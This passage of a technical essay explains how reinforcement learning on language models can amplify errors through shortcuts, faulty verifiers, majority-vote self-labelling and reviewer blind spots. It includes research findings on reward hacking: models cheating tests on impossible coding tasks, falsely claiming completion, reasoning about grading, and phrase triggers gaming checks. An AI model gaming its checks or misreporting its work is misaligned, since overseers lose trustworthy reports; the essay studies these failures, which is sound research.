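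For a small update, the spill-over has a simple formula. Suppose training samples answer y′ to instance x′, with reward r′ and baseline b′. The log-probability of answer y to some other instance x then changes by

Δ log π(y|x) ≈ η (r′ − b′) K,

where η is the step size and K is the dot product of ∇log π(y|x) and ∇log π(y′|x′). K measures how far the parameter change that favours one answer also favours the other. If K is positive, rewarding y′ makes y more likely. If it is negative, rewarding y′ makes y less likely.

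The total change in an answer is the sum of these terms over every sample in the batch. When all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, that problem's own terms are zero, but the terms from the other problems remain. K does not depend on whether y is the right answer to x, so the remaining terms can strengthen an error as easily as correct one.

### A shortcut that fails on rare instances

Suppose 95% of a task's instances are of a common kind and 5% are of a rare kind, and a model has two methods for solving them. A shortcut is always right on common instances and always wrong on rare ones, while a careful method is right 80% of the time on both. The model can't tell the two kinds apart, so it uses the shortcut at the same rate on both. At first, it chooses between the two methods at random.

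| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the shortcut | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on common instances | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on rare instances | 40% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 87.5% | 95% |

The reward in this example is correct on every instance, but training still favors the shortcut because its average reward is 0.95 and the careful method's is 0.80. The careful method averages 0.8 more reward than the shortcut on rare instances and only 0.2 less on common ones, but there are 19 common instances for every rare one. This gives the shortcut a net advantage of 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.15. The careful method would have the higher average only if rare instances made up more than 20% of the training set.

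This is error amplification in the full sense. The error rate on rare instances rises from 60% to 100%. If the shortcut always gives the same wrong answer to a given instance and the careful method's mistakes vary, that wrong answer's share of the errors also rises, from at least 83% to 100%. Taking more samples no longer helps, since pass@8 on a rare instance falls from 98% to zero.

Longer training makes the problem worse. A penalty for drifting from the base model would only partly limit the damage. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model would settle into using the shortcut 82% of the time, and its accuracy on rare instances would be about 15%.

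### If the model can tell the instances apart

The harm disappears if the model can recognise rare instances and training rewards it on both kinds, because it can then learn a separate preference for each. It learns to use the shortcut on common instances and the careful method on rare ones, so accuracy on rare instances rises from 40% to 80% and average accuracy reaches 99%. The preference on rare instances takes nearly five times as long to form because those instances contribute little to the average reward. If the training set contained no rare instances, this model would stay at 40% on them, while a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would still fall to zero.

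Real models presumably lie somewhere in between. Suppose an update on one kind of instance moves the model's preference on the other kind by 60% as much, measured in log-odds. Accuracy on rare instances first falls from 40% to about 24%, because common instances dominate the early updates. Once the model uses the shortcut on nearly all common instances, they produce only small updates, and the updates from rare instances dominate. Accuracy on rare instances then climbs towards 80%. Returning to 40% takes about three times as much training as reaching the low point did.

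By the low point of this run, training has amplified the errors, but it corrects them last if the run continues. A researcher's conclusion would therefore depend on when they stopped the run. In this model, any carry-over above about 21% causes an initial fall.

### Shortcuts in Atari games

Video games provide direct evidence that reinforcement learning finds shortcuts of this sort. In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents trained on the game use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to play sensibly, and the shortcut becomes visible only when someone changes the opponent.

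Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a set of such changes called HackAtari, which edits a game's memory while it runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. One version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, stops all the cars. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so a fall in score suggests that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

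Researchers tested ten kinds of agent on 17 games and about 30 variations, and every kind scored worse overall on the variations. SCoBots, agents that work from a list of the objects on the screen, had the smallest drop, at 20%. On the same measure, the drop was about six times as large for PPO and DQN, two standard methods that learn from raw pixels. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, had a much smaller drop than PPO and DQN and still scored above expert humans on average. The researchers also had 128 people practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a variation, and these people adapted far better than the agents did.

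The variations never appeared in training, so they are rare in the strictest sense, but most of them are not hard. HackAtari supports the claim that training rewards whatever works on common instances, but it does not show that training made the agents worse at the variations. An agent that played at random before training would also have done badly on the road with stopped cars, so its failures there may be errors that training left uncorrected. To show amplification, an experiment would need an agent that could already play the variation and lost that skill during training. Go programs that misjudge certain groups of stones may be another natural case of a shortcut.

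### Why an update spreads across prompts

How much training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another depends on how similarly the model represents the two. To choose its next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector. A final layer, the classifier, then turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the change in the answer into two parts, one from changes to the classifier and one from changes to the feature vectors.

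The part that works through the classifier, which Tomihari calls the Representation component, changes the token scores at the second prompt in the same pattern as at the first. Its size is the dot product of the two feature vectors. Suppose the model gave a sampled token a probability of 60% and the token received a positive reward. The update raises that token's score at the original position by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At another prompt whose feature vector has the same length and a similarity of 0.6, the score rises by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the same scale, whether or not the token makes sense there.

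The Gradient component, which works through the feature vectors, depends on how each vector responds to a change in the parameters, so its effect can differ between prompts. Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on this component.

Tomihari found that the feature vectors of two small language models mostly point in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity between different samples was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. The values varied much more for Qwen2.5-3B, whose lowest was 0.04, compared with a lowest of 0.25 for Pythia-2.8B.

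One explanation for rising confidence is based on these similarities. If no two feature vectors have a negative dot product, the Representation component raises a rewarded token more than any other token at every prompt. The model sampled that token from its own probabilities, so it was probably already likely. Training therefore strengthens existing preferences across prompts.

The assumption about dot products fits the measurements, though only barely for the least similar Qwen samples. A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only answers with positive rewards. When an answer's reward is below the baseline, the sign flips and the same mechanism makes its tokens less likely at every prompt. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right and the algorithm subtracts the group average, the updates to a token that is equally common in right and wrong answers roughly cancel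 out. The tokens that become more likely across prompts would then be those more common in right answers to problems the model can already solve. These tokens could reflect a useful habit, such as checking each step, or a shortcut.

Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated during training. Their average entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, was 1.52 after one pass over the high-reward data and 2.44 after one pass over the low-reward data. Sampled answers also became more alike in meaning and style. These measurements show growing confidence, but they don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show whether the model became more confident in its errors.

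Other evidence suggests that much of what reinforcement learning changes is shared between tasks. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 8 models and 7 algorithms, a single dominant component of the change in the weights recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. This result would be unlikely if training changed the model separately for each problem, although a single component can still affect different inputs differently.

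Training a model on some problems often improves its answers to others. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base models on the same data, some with reinforcement learning and some with supervised training. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 78.5% to 89.5% on school science questions. Supervised training left its CommonsenseQA score nearly unchanged at 19.6% and lowered its science score to 51.8%. However, reinforcement learning slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's CommonsenseQA score, from 77.6% to 76.1%.

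To find out what carried over, Shi and colleagues looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. Across all the tasks, a small set of internal features was more active in the trained model on these questions. Switching these features off made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the base model better. Because the analysis left out questions that went from right to wrong, it could not reveal features that cause new errors.

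### Easy problems can hold back hard ones

Training on easy problems can also slow progress on hard ones. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described a version of this before reinforcement learning on language models was common. An agent generates its own training data, so it collects most of its rewards from what it already does well. If skills share a network, this can force the agent to learn them one after another, with a long plateau before each, even when learning them together would be faster.

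When a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, training with exact gradients pushes up the log-odds of the right answer with a strength of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The push from a problem with a 30% success rate is therefore 21 times as strong as the push from one with a 1% success rate. If the harder problem stays at 1%, the two are equal only once the easier one reaches 99%. If the problems need conflicting changes to the shared parameters, training favors the easier one until the model has almost learned it.

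Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. They collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, then trained the model either on these alone or on a mixture with easier problems. The smaller mixture added 256 easier problems with a success rate of about 30%. The table shows the results on the hard training problems and on the 2025 AIME. The guided versions use the paper's proposed remedy, in which the model also trains on hard problems with the beginning of a solution supplied.

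| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard, guided | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard, guided, 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

As Qu and colleagues added more easy problems, the model did better on the AIME but solved the hard problems less often. A developer who tracked only the AIME would have chosen the mixture with 1,000 easy problems and lost most of the progress on the hard set.

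Even in that mixture, however, the model solved hard problems more often than the base model did. Easy problems prevented a correction that training on hard problems alone would have made, which leaves errors uncorrected but does not amplify them. (The base model's own score is above zero presumably because fresh attempts solved a few problems that the first 128 had missed.)

Dilution may also explain part of the shortfall. With 1,000 easy problems added, the hard ones make up only about a fifth of the training set, so a run of the same length trains on each of them less often. A smaller experiment tests interference more directly. Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem and one easy problem that was either closely related or unrelated to it. The two easy problems were about equally difficult for the base model, but the unrelated one delayed learning of the hard problem much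 more than the related one did. Dilution would not explain that difference, although an experiment on so few problems can't show how common the effect is.

Several obvious fixes failed. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its next-token choices increasingly random without making more hard problems solvable. Loosening the clipping limit to give rare successes more influence caused similar problems. Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training. The pass@k method gives wrong answers some credit to encourage variety, which narrows the difference in credit between right and wrong answers on problems where right answers are already scarce.

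The remedy, called POPE, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. It uses the shortest opening that lets the base model finish the problem correctly at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on an equal mixture of the original problems and versions that include the opening, with an instruction to continue from it. Training rewards the model only for what it writes after the opening.

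The model trained with guidance on the mixture with 1,000 easy problems scored 14.0% on the hard set, compared with 2.2% without guidance, and kept its AIME score. The test problems came without openings, so what the model had learned from guided versions carried over to plain problems. Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model goes back over earlier steps as it reasons, and so practises the part of the solution it would have to find by itself. When they told the model not to restate anything from the opening, it did better on the guided problems and worse on the plain ones, as expected if this explanation is correct.

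Supervised training on the full human solutions was far less effective, reaching only 2.0% on the hard set and cutting the AIME score to 33.9%, well below the base model's. Openings therefore seem to help by producing successes that training can reinforce, much as the puzzle models needed enough successful groups to learn the switch.

### Lucky successes on hard problems

Training on hard problems can also affect answers to easier ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* divided a set of maths problems by the base model's success rate over eight attempts and trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on each part. Problems of medium difficulty helped most and the hardest helped least. Training on the whole set gave worse results than training on only the easy and medium problems.

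The likely reason is that a success on a very hard problem may not come from good reasoning. One problem required the model to find an angle from a pair of parallel lines, a labelled angle of 130° and a right angle. The model wrote only the final answer, 40, and was rewarded because it was correct. On other harmful problems, some successful attempts contained calculation errors, misread questions or missing steps. Training on overly hard problems also led models to repeat answers and skip necessary computation.

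When a model skips the working and gets the right answer by luck, GRPO reinforces skipping the working. If that answer is the only correct one in a group of eight, it has more than twice the influence of a correct answer in an evenly split group.

The study's runs on single problems, ten from each difficulty class, suggest how the harm develops. In the runs it illustrates, the model moved much further from the base model before reaching a high reward on the hard problem than on the easy or medium one. Performance on other problems often suffered late in training, as the effects built up. Restricting the hard set to problems the model failed more persistently did not make results steadily worse, so the success rate alone does not identify the harmful problems.

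This is the clearest case of amplification among the language-model results here, because accuracy on some problems fell below the base model's level. But the study tests the extreme case of training on a single problem. In an ordinary run with thousands of problems, successes on other problems would counteract a habit of giving only the answer whenever it led to mistakes. The poor results from mixed training suggest that they don't counteract it completely. One remedy the study proposes is to rewrite a hard problem so that the model reasons backwards, which makes genuine successes easier to sample.

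### What varied training favours

More variety in the training set should weaken narrow shortcuts. In the worked example, the shortcut stops being the better strategy once it fails on more than 20% of instances. An agent trained against many different Pong opponents would gain little from watching the opponent's paddle.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments over strategies that work in only one. One strategy that works across many environments is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score instead of simply trying to do the task.

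The arithmetic is similar to that of the shortcut. Suppose a training run is divided equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can earn rewards in 1% of attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn them in all attempts. The general strategy may therefore start out much rarer than any of the tricks and still overtake them. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that enough extra diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out less likely. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial likelihood and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

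The prediction could mean better or worse answers on hard instances, because careful reasoning works across environments, but so does working out what the automatic check will accept. If the check is reliable everywhere, the two strategies give the same answers on any problem the model can solve. They give different answers where the check is wrong, and more varied training could make the resulting errors more consistent.

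## When the reward is wrong on hard instances

A faulty check does most of its harm on hard problems. Suppose an automatic check accepts every right answer and also 5% of wrong ones. On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, 83% of accepted answers are wrong, so training mostly rewards errors.

Checks also tend to be less accurate on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, general-purpose language models acting as judges lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items. In another, a judge with no answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Unit tests can pass incorrect programs because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A repeated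 search for loopholes found known-incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When there is no answer key, developers sometimes use the model's most common answer as the label, but that answer is usually wrong on hard questions.

### Random and systematic errors

A random verifier error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose the check flips its verdict with probability e. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e. If p is the success rate, the average reward is e + (1 − 2e)p, and the expected advantages are

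right answer: (1 − e) − e − (1 − 2e)p = (1 − 2e)(1 − p)

wrong answer: e − e − (1 − 2e)p = −(1 − 2e)p.

Without the flips, the expected advantages would be 1 − p and −p. Random flips multiply both by 1 − 2e, so learning is slower but heads in the same direction as long as e is below one half.

On a hard problem, noise in the reward can still overwhelm the signal. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and 10% of rewards are flipped, it gets 11 rewards for wrong answers for each one it gets for a right answer. Penalties for wrong answers outweigh those rewards on average, but only over many samples.

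A systematic error in the reward depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a format, a keyword or a particular wrong result. A model can learn to produce whatever the check wrongly accepts. The table shows one exact update, with a step size of 1, for the earlier model that gives wrong answer A 70% of the time, wrong answer B 25% and the right answer 5%.

| | Before | Correct reward | 20% random flips | A always accepted |
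|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 70% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Wrong answer B | 25% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 19.0% |
| Right answer | 5% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.6% |

If the check always accepts the wrong answer A, then A and the right answer earn the same reward, and training widens the gap in favor of whichever was already more common. The acceptance rate rises from 75% to 81% while accuracy falls.

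### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute these sums exactly, so the researchers could add chosen mistakes to a perfect check and still track true accuracy. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each.

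They call the outcome a delay if accuracy lags but ends near the level reached with a correct reward, a plateau if it levels off below that, and a collapse if it falls. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
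| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but added repeated words that confused the language detector.

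Wrongly accepting near misses did more harm. By about step 50, the check was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so training could do little to correct them. With the 10% tolerance, OLMo's pass@16 fell from 75.8% to 70.4%, even though its single-attempt accuracy more than tripled. On some problems, near misses had apparently replaced correct answers that the base model could still find.

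Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with each word. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and then made up the output.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse. "Reason step by" initially appeared in 12.8% of answers, and the model trained with it ended up repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but initially appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model trained with that phrase learned to solve the problems without it and reached 89% accuracy.

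The check's error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. When the check accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made strictly fewer mistakes, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Using a perfect check on one step in ten largely fixed the runs that would have plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The experiment did not link the mistakes to difficulty, so it shows how a faulty reward affects training but doesn't measure how often the reward is faulty on hard problems.

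Gupta and Joshi also conclude, from a wider set of studies, that how often a check errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one study, incomplete tests for short programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. Training did not correct these errors, but the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study, a language-model judge tended to reward phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

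Wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes fall between these extremes. They lowered average maths accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, and they pushed pass@k below the base model's for k above 1. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

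### The growth of accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for when wrongly accepted answers take over. They assume exact gradients and a fixed check that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let G be the probability of a right answer, H the probability of an accepted error, a = G + H the acceptance rate, and q = H/a the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

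d/dt log(H/G) = a(1 − a) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|²],

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers.

The last term is never negative, and it grows with q. The more often a model makes accepted errors, the more those errors contribute to the next update, which can create a feedback loop. The sign of the other term depends on the task. It is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. If learning to do the task properly makes accepted errors less likely, the term is negative and can outweigh the feedback.

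In a small simulated decision task, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, accuracy and reward both improved. At 30%, accuracy improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout, while reward kept rising.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record cannot reveal these errors. The same check could be used in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Because training uses only the check's verdicts, both worlds produce the same answers, rewards and gradients, and no monitor limited to that record can tell them apart. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers. The proof does not cover a reviewer who understands the task, since that reviewer has information about correctness from outside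 the record.

The researchers then tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a string according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, the researchers used true labels for accepted answers to reduce errors without slowing the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they labelled every accepted answer and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter of them. The researchers measured amplification, but in a task built to produce it. The model had already learned from examples in which 30% of the answers were errors that the check would accept.

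### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

Some reward errors are harmless. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified setting with one input and exact gradients. Training generally makes a wrong answer less likely even when its reward is too high, as long as that reward is below the model's current average. A mistaken reward also has little effect if the answer is very rare at the start, because the size of an answer's own update is proportional to its probability.

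Neither exemption offers much protection on a hard problem. The average reward is close to zero, so almost any credit for a wrong answer exceeds it. The guarantee for rare answers also weakens exponentially as training gets longer.

An error in the reward can even help if it withholds credit from a mediocre answer. In one example from Shang and colleagues, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more common than the best one, training first concentrates on it and then stalls, since almost every sample earns the same reward. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer −1 avoids the stall. They proved that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer at the start.

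They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model, to follow pairs of instructions, with each instruction being something like "start the response with a verb". They compared giving half credit for each instruction with giving credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while all-or-nothing credit let it learn both. When the two were similarly difficult, both reward schemes usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where half credit taught both instructions and all-or-nothing credit failed. All-or-nothing credit also requires the model to succeed occasionally, which it seldom does on a hard problem. ExpRL rewards partial progress first and only final answers later, which may avoid both problems.

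### Learning from the majority vote

Error amplification is clearest when a model supplies its own labels. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This requires no answer key, so developers can use the method on the test questions themselves.

If the vote always picks the model's most common answer m, the exact update raises m's logit at the rate π_m(1 − π_m) and lowers the logit of every other answer i at the rate π_i π_m. The most common answer therefore gains at every step, whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the error rate, the concentration of errors and the model's confidence in its main error all rise. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. According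 to figures Gupta and Joshi take from it, the share is 26% on MATH-500 and 73% on the 2024 AIME.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes a wrong reward more harmful in two situations. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points to weak agreement. If only two of eight answers agree, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, so training can strongly reinforce a wrong answer that has little support. *JURY-RL* (2026) points to strong agreement. If seven of eight answers agree, each of the seven gets only +0.38, but the eighth gets −2.65. If the seven are wrong and the eighth is right, training heavily penalizes the only correct answer.

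Yet the method often works, at least for a while. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. Only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Suppose 64 answers to a question are all wrong and 10 of them agree. The other 54 correctly get no reward, so 84% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. That percentage overstates the quality of the training signal, because training reinforces only the 10 wrong answers that agree. *TRUER* (2026) confirms that most of the remaining reward errors are wrong answers that get rewarded, while overall reward accuracy still looks high.

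Another possible reason for the gains is that errors on different questions cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares majority-vote rewards with true ones over a whole batch to see whether the differences have a common component. Without one, the shared parameters can still move in roughly the right direction. This could raise average accuracy by improving behavior that is general across questions, but a question's own updates could still strengthen its wrong majority answer.

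*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got wrong throughout training or lost along the way. At first, the correct answer won the vote on these problems in about 58% of steps. By the last third of training it almost never did, and problems that had got worse rarely recovered. The final figure is low partly because the researchers selected problems that ended badly. The starting figure is more informative because it shows that the model had often been right on problems it later lost. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the same study, three models lost the correct answer on 21.6% of problems during training and gained it on 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

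In longer runs on larger training sets, even average performance eventually falls. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which every reward derived from the model's own outputs led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study's run, the accuracy of sampled answers fell from 44% to 2.4%.

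Outside information prevents much of this damage. JURY-RL rewards a majority answer only if a proof checker confirms it. In one comparison, it averaged 35.4% over nine benchmarks, against 35.6% for training with true labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* proposes withholding positive rewards unless the leading answer has strong support and a clear margin. This avoids rewarding weak majorities but still rewards a wrong answer that the model repeats confidently.

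### Errors that pass human review

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that have no clear marking scheme and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety. They argue that training for approval on such tasks will leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 50% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. A reviewer approves all the right answers, 5% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle errors. The average approval rate is 50.5%, well below the rate for subtle errors. After one exact update with a step size of 1, right answers rise to 49.3%, obvious errors fall to 40.3% and subtle errors rise to 10.4%. The model is more accurate, but the share of its mistakes that are subtle rises from 17% to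 21%. A second update raises that share to 25%, even though subtle errors fall to 10.3% of all answers because right answers grow faster.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect errors that are hard to catch. AI systems may make mistakes unlike those that human reviewers have learned to look for, and copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes. These arguments concern future systems doing safety research, and the paper does not measure whether errors become harder to detect during training.

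An impossible task is the extreme case of a hard instance, because no right answer exists and any answer that passes the check is wrong. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, report how current models behave on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

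According to the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the 29% comes from a test by Apollo Research. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the rise was specific to the impossible task.

The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports Anthropic's results. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also cheated 45% of the time by default. An instruction not to cheat cut the rate to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. So in many of the cases where Opus 4.7 cheated, it could have acted honestly instead, for example by reporting that the task could not be done.

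These tests show that models often give false or improper answers when they cannot succeed honestly. They do not establish that reinforcement learning made this more common, because they measure finished models, and successive versions differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

Later models show no single trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported, though it also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The evaluation organisation METR found so much cheating by one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it could not settle on a measure of the model's ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any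 model before it*, METR estimated that the model could handle tasks that take humans 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

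## Self-play in games where perfect play is known

The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a program that trains on the results of its own games cannot win by exploiting a faulty check. Perfect play is known for tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and chess positions with up to seven pieces, but not for the whole of chess or Go. Where it is known, researchers can test a program against it even in positions the program would never reach on its own.

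Self-play complicates the question of whether training amplifies errors, because these programs normally start from a network with random weights, which has no settled errors to make worse. Comparing an earlier and a later stage of the same run is more informative than comparing the trained network with the initial one.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone, and many later programs use its method. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and a value for the position. The value predicts the game's result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

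To choose a move, the program runs a tree search made up of several hundred simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows one line of play. At every step it takes the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, and P(a) is the move's prior. N is the number of simulations so far from that position, and n(a) is the number of those that took move a. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for each move along the way.

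The program then picks its move according to the visit counts. If 600 of 800 simulations began with the same move, that move has a 75% share. The shares also become the training target for the priors, so the network learns to predict which moves a search would favour. When the game ends, its result becomes the target for the value of every position in it. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a s(a) log P(a),

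where z is the result, v is the predicted value and s(a) is a move's share of the visits. The updated network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

Search gives AlphaZero an advantage over a plain policy gradient, which gets feedback on a move only by playing it. The search can try a move with a low prior probability and, if it leads to good positions, give it a larger share of its visits than that prior. Training then raises the prior, but this correction fails if the search never tries the move.

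### Good moves that the search misses

Suppose c is 1.5, a good move has a prior of 0.001, and its apparent value is 0.1 below the favourite's. Before its first visit, the good move has an exploration bonus of 1.5 × 0.001 × √N. Ignoring the favourite's own bonus, the search first tries the move when this reaches 0.1:

N = (0.1 / 0.0015)² ≈ 4,400.

Including the favourite's bonus raises the figure to about 6,300. A program that runs 800 simulations per move would not try the good move.

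The search gives each unvisited move a default value. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a version that sets this value to 0, halfway between a win and a loss. If the favourite seems to be winning, with an average value of 0.9, the search takes about 360,000 simulations to first visit the good move. The search soon tries unvisited moves if the favourite seems to be losing, because their default value is then higher than the favourite's.

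A move with no visits has a training target of zero, so training lowers its prior further. Halving the prior quadruples the number of simulations needed for a first visit. Neglect can therefore turn into amplification, but slowly, because the gradient on a move's logit is proportional to its prior. At a prior of 0.001, the gradient is so small that training on other positions could easily have a larger effect on the logit, and could raise or lower it.

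AlphaZero counters the problem by adding random noise to the priors during training. As Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe it, the prior becomes

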